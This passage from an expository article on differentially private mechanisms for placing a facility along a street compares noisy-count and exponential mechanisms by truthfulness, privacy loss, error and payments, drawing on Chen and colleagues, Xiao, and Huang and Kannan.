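- If the lie leaves the placement unchanged, the trip is the same. The privacy part is also the same, because it depends on the placement and the mechanism and not on what the agent actually reported.
- If the lie changes the placement, the facility moves at least one site further away. The privacy part changes by at most 2F(e^ε).

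Reporting truthfully is therefore always best for an agent if neighbouring sites are at least 2F(e^ε) apart. With five sites, the spacing is 0.25, so the condition holds if the agent cares no more about any placement's effect on its privacy than about a distance of one eighth of the street's length. The same argument covers agents who consider not reporting at all.

The number of agents doesn't appear in this condition, which is surprising at first. Suppose 667 agents live at site 0 and 333 at site 1, and ε = 0.1. One report changes the placement with a probability of about three in a billion, so honesty barely shortens an agent's expected trip. If honesty carried a fixed privacy harm equivalent to even a millionth of the street's length, everybody would prefer to lie. This doesn't happen in Chen and colleagues' model because lying changes an agent's privacy harm only in the rare draws where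 it also changes the placement. In those draws, honesty saves the agent a trip along the whole street.

The planner has to choose ε from outside knowledge of how much agents care about privacy. If it underestimates how much some agents care, the others still have a reason to be honest, because each agent's guarantee holds whatever the others report.

The two-case argument works only if agents live at the sites. An agent halfway between two sites doesn't care which one the planner chooses, so even a slight privacy concern could determine what it reports. The planner must also keep the added votes secret, because an observer who knew them could often learn as much from the placement as from an ordinary median.

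Chen and colleagues list further limits. A small change in what others believe can have a large effect if it moves somebody just below a hiring threshold. The model also leaves out what an observer can learn about one person from other people's reports. For example, an observer who knows that a whole family lives at the same site may be able to infer the last member's address from the rest of the family's reports.

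### Publishing the counts can make lying worthwhile

A planner might want to publish the noisy counts as well, so that other agencies can use them to place schools or clinics. Under Xiao's noise, the entire list of counts is (ε, η)-private, and no agent can shorten its trip by lying. But Xiao proves that agents who value privacy may then prefer to lie.

Suppose there are five sites, ε = 0.1, η is one in a million, and 10,000 other agents report 0. The planner adds at most 618 votes at each site, so the facility always goes to 0 and the last agent's report has no effect on its trip. But if that agent lives at 0.75 and reports it truthfully, the published count at 0.75 is slightly more likely to be high. If the agent instead reports 0 wherever it lives, its report reveals nothing about its location and its trip stays the same.

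Xiao's general theorem also covers finer grids, where an agent's report might still affect the outcome in some draws. For suitable reports by the others, the agent's loss from always reporting 0 shrinks exponentially with n, while the privacy it loses by reporting honestly stays at order ε. He proves a similar result for any published summary that accurately answers a rich enough set of counting questions about the agents.

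This conclusion relies on Xiao's assumption that a report chosen without regard to the agent's true location involves no loss of privacy. Pai and Roth retell an objection from *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* to one measure of this kind. Suppose half of people prefer rye bread and half prefer wheat, everyone finds their own preference embarrassing, and a shop gives each customer the sandwich they ask for. Under this measure, an honest order reveals everything and a random order reveals nothing, but an onlooker sees the same thing in both cases, a customer who is equally likely to have rye or wheat. If the onlooker believes that customers order at random, a customer can order honestly and be just as well protected.

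In Chen and colleagues' model, an agent's loss of privacy depends on what observers can infer, not on how the agent chose its report. But their argument for truthfulness fails if the planner publishes the counts. A lie can then change the published counts without changing the placement, so the agent may gain privacy without having to travel farther. Their noise would make the problem worse because it is never negative, so a published count of zero would reveal that no agent had reported that site.

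### Charging agents for their influence

As described earlier, suitable payments make honesty exactly optimal under the exponential mechanism, because that mechanism minimises the expected social cost minus 2/ε times the entropy of the lottery. Huang and Kannan prove that it does so by rewriting the total for any lottery as

(2/ε) × KL divergence from the exponential mechanism's lottery + a constant.

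The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The exponential mechanism's lottery is therefore the unique minimizer.

Pai and Roth suggest imagining an extra player who wants only a high entropy. Each agent then pays for the harm that it does to everybody else, including this player:

payment = (total for the others and the entropy player, with the agent's report) − (the lowest total they could have had without it).

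The second term doesn't depend on the agent's report, so it doesn't affect the incentive to be honest. This term is the lowest possible total, so the payment is never negative, and an agent that is indifferent between all placements pays nothing.

The payments are small. In the earlier two-site example at ε = 1, an honest agent at 1/4 pays 0.016, in units of the street's length. In general, an agent's payment equals 2/ε times the KL divergence between the lotteries with and without its report. The changes a report makes to the log-weights differ by at most ε/2 between any two sites, so a standard inequality limits the divergence to ε²/32 and the payment to ε/16. At ε = 0.1 on a street one kilometre long, no agent pays more than the equivalent of about six metres of travel.

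The payments can leak information, since each one depends on the other agents' reports. Huang and Kannan suggest sending each agent its bill in confidence and adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, using only the fact that payments lie between 0 and 1. Payments here are at most ε/16, so noise of scale 1/16 is enough, but at ε = 0.1 this is still ten times the largest payment. Agents must therefore be willing to accept a bill that is correct only on average. If all the bills are public, the noise on each has to grow with the number of agents.

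Huang and Kannan point out that Xiao's method needs a small set of possible reports, while theirs works for any problem in which the planner maximises total welfare and can charge payments. Their method therefore also covers facilities in the plane and several facilities at once. The planner can favour some placements in advance, for example where land is cheap, and suitable payments still make it optimal to report honestly.

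Their model doesn't include agents who value privacy, but Chen and colleagues handle them with a separate payment rule. It adds noise to the total value of each outcome, picks the outcome with the highest noisy total, and publishes payment information only about outcomes that came close to winning. An agent's report then rarely affects the published information unless it has a comparable chance of changing the outcome. The rule needs a finite list of outcomes and utilities in whole units, and its error bound grows with the square of the number of outcomes.

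### Which mechanism to choose

| Mechanism | Largest expected gain from a lie | Privacy | Expected excess in social cost | Possible locations | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism | at most tanh(ε/4) | ε | at most 2/ε | whole street | no |
| Noisy counts, Xiao | 0 | (ε, η) | order √n × log(n/η)/ε | whole street, rounded to about √n sites | no |
| Noisy counts, Chen and colleagues | 0 | ε | less than 2q/ε | q sites | no |
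| Exponential mechanism with payments | 0 | ε for the placement; bills need their own noise | at most 2/ε | whole street | yes |

For placing a single bus stop at one of a few possible sites, the noisy-count mechanism of Chen and colleagues is hard to improve on. It requires no payments, no agent can shorten its trip by lying, and the error per agent approaches zero as the population grows. Because the mechanism is ε-private, it also limits how much agents with unusual preferences can gain by misreporting.

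The plain exponential mechanism has a better guarantee when exact locations matter, but that guarantee assumes agents report honestly despite the small gains from lying. Otherwise, its advantage can disappear. In the earlier example with two sites and 600 agents at 0.45, false reports lead the exponential mechanism to site 0. The noisy-count mechanism rounds 0.45 to 0 from the start, which leads it to the same site.

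With several facilities and no payments, an approximately truthful mechanism is often the only practical private option. Xiao's method can add noise to any truthful rule that uses only the counts, but the result can't be much better than the original rule. For two facilities, the deterministic rule that builds at the leftmost and rightmost reports would almost always build at 0 and 1, because the noise usually adds votes at both ends.

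Later work has studied private placement when the planner also pays for each facility it opens. *Facility Location Problem in Differential Privacy Model Revisited* (Esencayi, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2019) gets within a factor of order (log n)/ε of the lowest possible cost, assuming the planner may publish more sites than it uses. *Facility Location Problem under Local Differential Privacy without Super-set Assumption* (Pfisterer, Hillebrand and Suppakitpaisarn, 2025) drops that assumption for a modified problem and gets within a constant factor plus a small additive error. In this second setting, agents add noise to their own data before sending it, so they don't have to trust the planner with the raw data. The truthfulness results above don't carry over because, as noted earlier, these agents have a reason to skip the noise.
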